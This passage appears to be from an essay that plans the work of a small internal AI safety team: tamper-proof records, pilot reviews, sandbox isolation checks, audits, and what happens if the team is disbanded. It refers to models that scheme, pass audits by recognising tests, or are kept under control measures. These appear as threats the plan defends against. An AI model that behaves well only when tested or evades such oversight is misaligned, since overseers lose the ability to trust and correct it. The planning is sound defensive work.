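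Outsiders may struggle to build the tool. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* points out that the top language models are closed to everyone except their developers, and an irresponsible leading company is unlikely to give outsiders much access. A responsible rival at least has fairly similar models of its own to test the tool on.

Other companies may not use even a good safety tool. The *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of Greenblatt and Larsen's draft, describes an extreme form of doing safety research for other companies, which they call "self immolation". A responsible company in the lead would stop making its AI more capable, let others overtake it, and put all its effort into safety research that the new leader could use. Greenblatt and Larsen find it plausible that competitors would fail to apply alignment techniques from outside, but they warn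 that this argument may be self-serving because it gives a company an excuse to stay in the lead. They expect chief executives to reject the idea anyway.

Greenblatt and Larsen expect competitors to adopt an alignment solution if it takes few enough resources, but they expect those racing hard to skip one that takes many. An outsider who wants to help the ten should therefore probably prefer a tool that takes few resources and removes 5% of the risk to a resource-intensive one that might remove 20%.

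The team may not know which of the two situations it's in, because companies hide some of what their AI can do. A commenter on *Ten people on the inside* suggested that it would be useful if a company could prove its lead without revealing how it got there, and if rivals made enforceable promises to yield. Nobody in the discussion had a method for this. The review is the best place to start in both situations, so the team needs to know which one it's in only when it decides whether to spend time publishing things for others.

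### An order of work

The example suggests which tasks to choose but not when to do them. To set the order, the team also has to ask which tasks get harder with delay and which help the others. The order below is an inference from the example and the earlier estimates, and no author has proposed it for such a team. It assumes a team of ten with about 20 usable person-months in its first three months.

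The team should use the first three weeks for work that can't wait. It should request access to the systems it will need, since approval may take weeks. It should get the company to keep full records that the AI can't change, and to save a copy of each model before any training that might make its reasoning harder to read. It should also list the places where AI runs without review. This takes perhaps two person-months. Record-keeping starts this early because nobody can record what has already happened, and because the records may raise q.

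The team spends the rest of the first three months mainly on a pilot review of the AI use where an undetected problem would do the most harm. This takes six to nine person-months. Checking whether test environments are isolated takes another two or three. These checks weren't in the worked example, but they take little enough time that almost any team should do them. An adopted audit takes three or four person-months, and the written request for expansion takes one. Including the first three weeks, the total is 14 to 19 person-months. The short alignment projects get whatever time remains. They would need four or five person-months, so the team may have to cut them.

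If there's still time after three months, the team can extend the review to more of the company's AI use, repeat the audit on each new model, and do more of the alignment research it had postponed. It should leave security projects until the security department asks for help with something specific, since a 30% chance of success doesn't justify spending 50 person-months.

Thirty people with three months can do the same things in parallel. By the same calculation, they have about 60 usable person-months, so they don't have to cut the alignment projects, and most of the remaining time should probably go to a wider review. If the company leads the field and is irresponsible, the team should also spend a few days telling outsiders what kind of tool the company could use, as far as company rules allow. The team can skip this if the company is one of several in an equal position. If an accident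 frightens the company's leaders in week five, the team should drop the schedule and submit its request, even if it's unfinished.

### What if one assumption is wrong?

*We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* criticises plans in which every step has to work. Its example is Google's April 2025 safety plan, which it considers the best from a leading AI company. That plan depends on at least eight conditions. If each independently had a 90% chance of holding, all eight would hold only 43% of the time. The alternative is a plan whose actions depend on different conditions, so that if one condition turns out to be false, other actions can still work.

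The order of work does fairly well by this standard, because its tasks mostly depend on different things:

| Task | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Pilot review | The AI's records reveal harmful behaviour, and somebody acts on the warnings |
| Isolation checks | Colleagues repair the holes that the team finds |
| Adopted audit | The model doesn't recognise the test and behave well for it |
| Request for expansion | Leaders change their minds |
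| Short alignment projects | The tests measure the right thing, and colleagues use the results |

If the model is scheming and passes every audit, the isolation checks still help, and the review may catch what the audit missed. Greenblatt and Larsen similarly treat control and the avoidance of scheming as independent defences, so one can still work if the other fails without anyone noticing. If the leaders never change their minds, the team loses only the month it spent on the request.

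However, all five tasks need the team to keep existing and keep its access. The breadth-first essay argues that breadth matters most at the root of a plan, because most of the probability lies there. The order of work has almost no breadth at that point, so if the company dissolves the team or shuts it out of the important projects, nearly all of the work can be lost at once.

The worked example doesn't show this danger because its total of 17.2 points is an average. If the four tasks in the 120-month set succeed or fail independently, the chance that none of them removes any risk is about 3.5%. Suppose instead that the audit's entire 20% chance of failure comes from the company disbanding the team, which would also end the other three tasks. Each task's chance of success and the average stay the same, but the chance of removing no risk rises to 20%.

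The team can reduce this danger by doing work that will last without it, such as repairing a test environment. The security department can take over the review, and colleagues who train models can keep running a fixed set of test questions. Finding people to take over takes time, and they may do the job less carefully than the team would. But the team should start looking as soon as the pilot works, because if it waits until after the first three months, the company may already have disbanded it.
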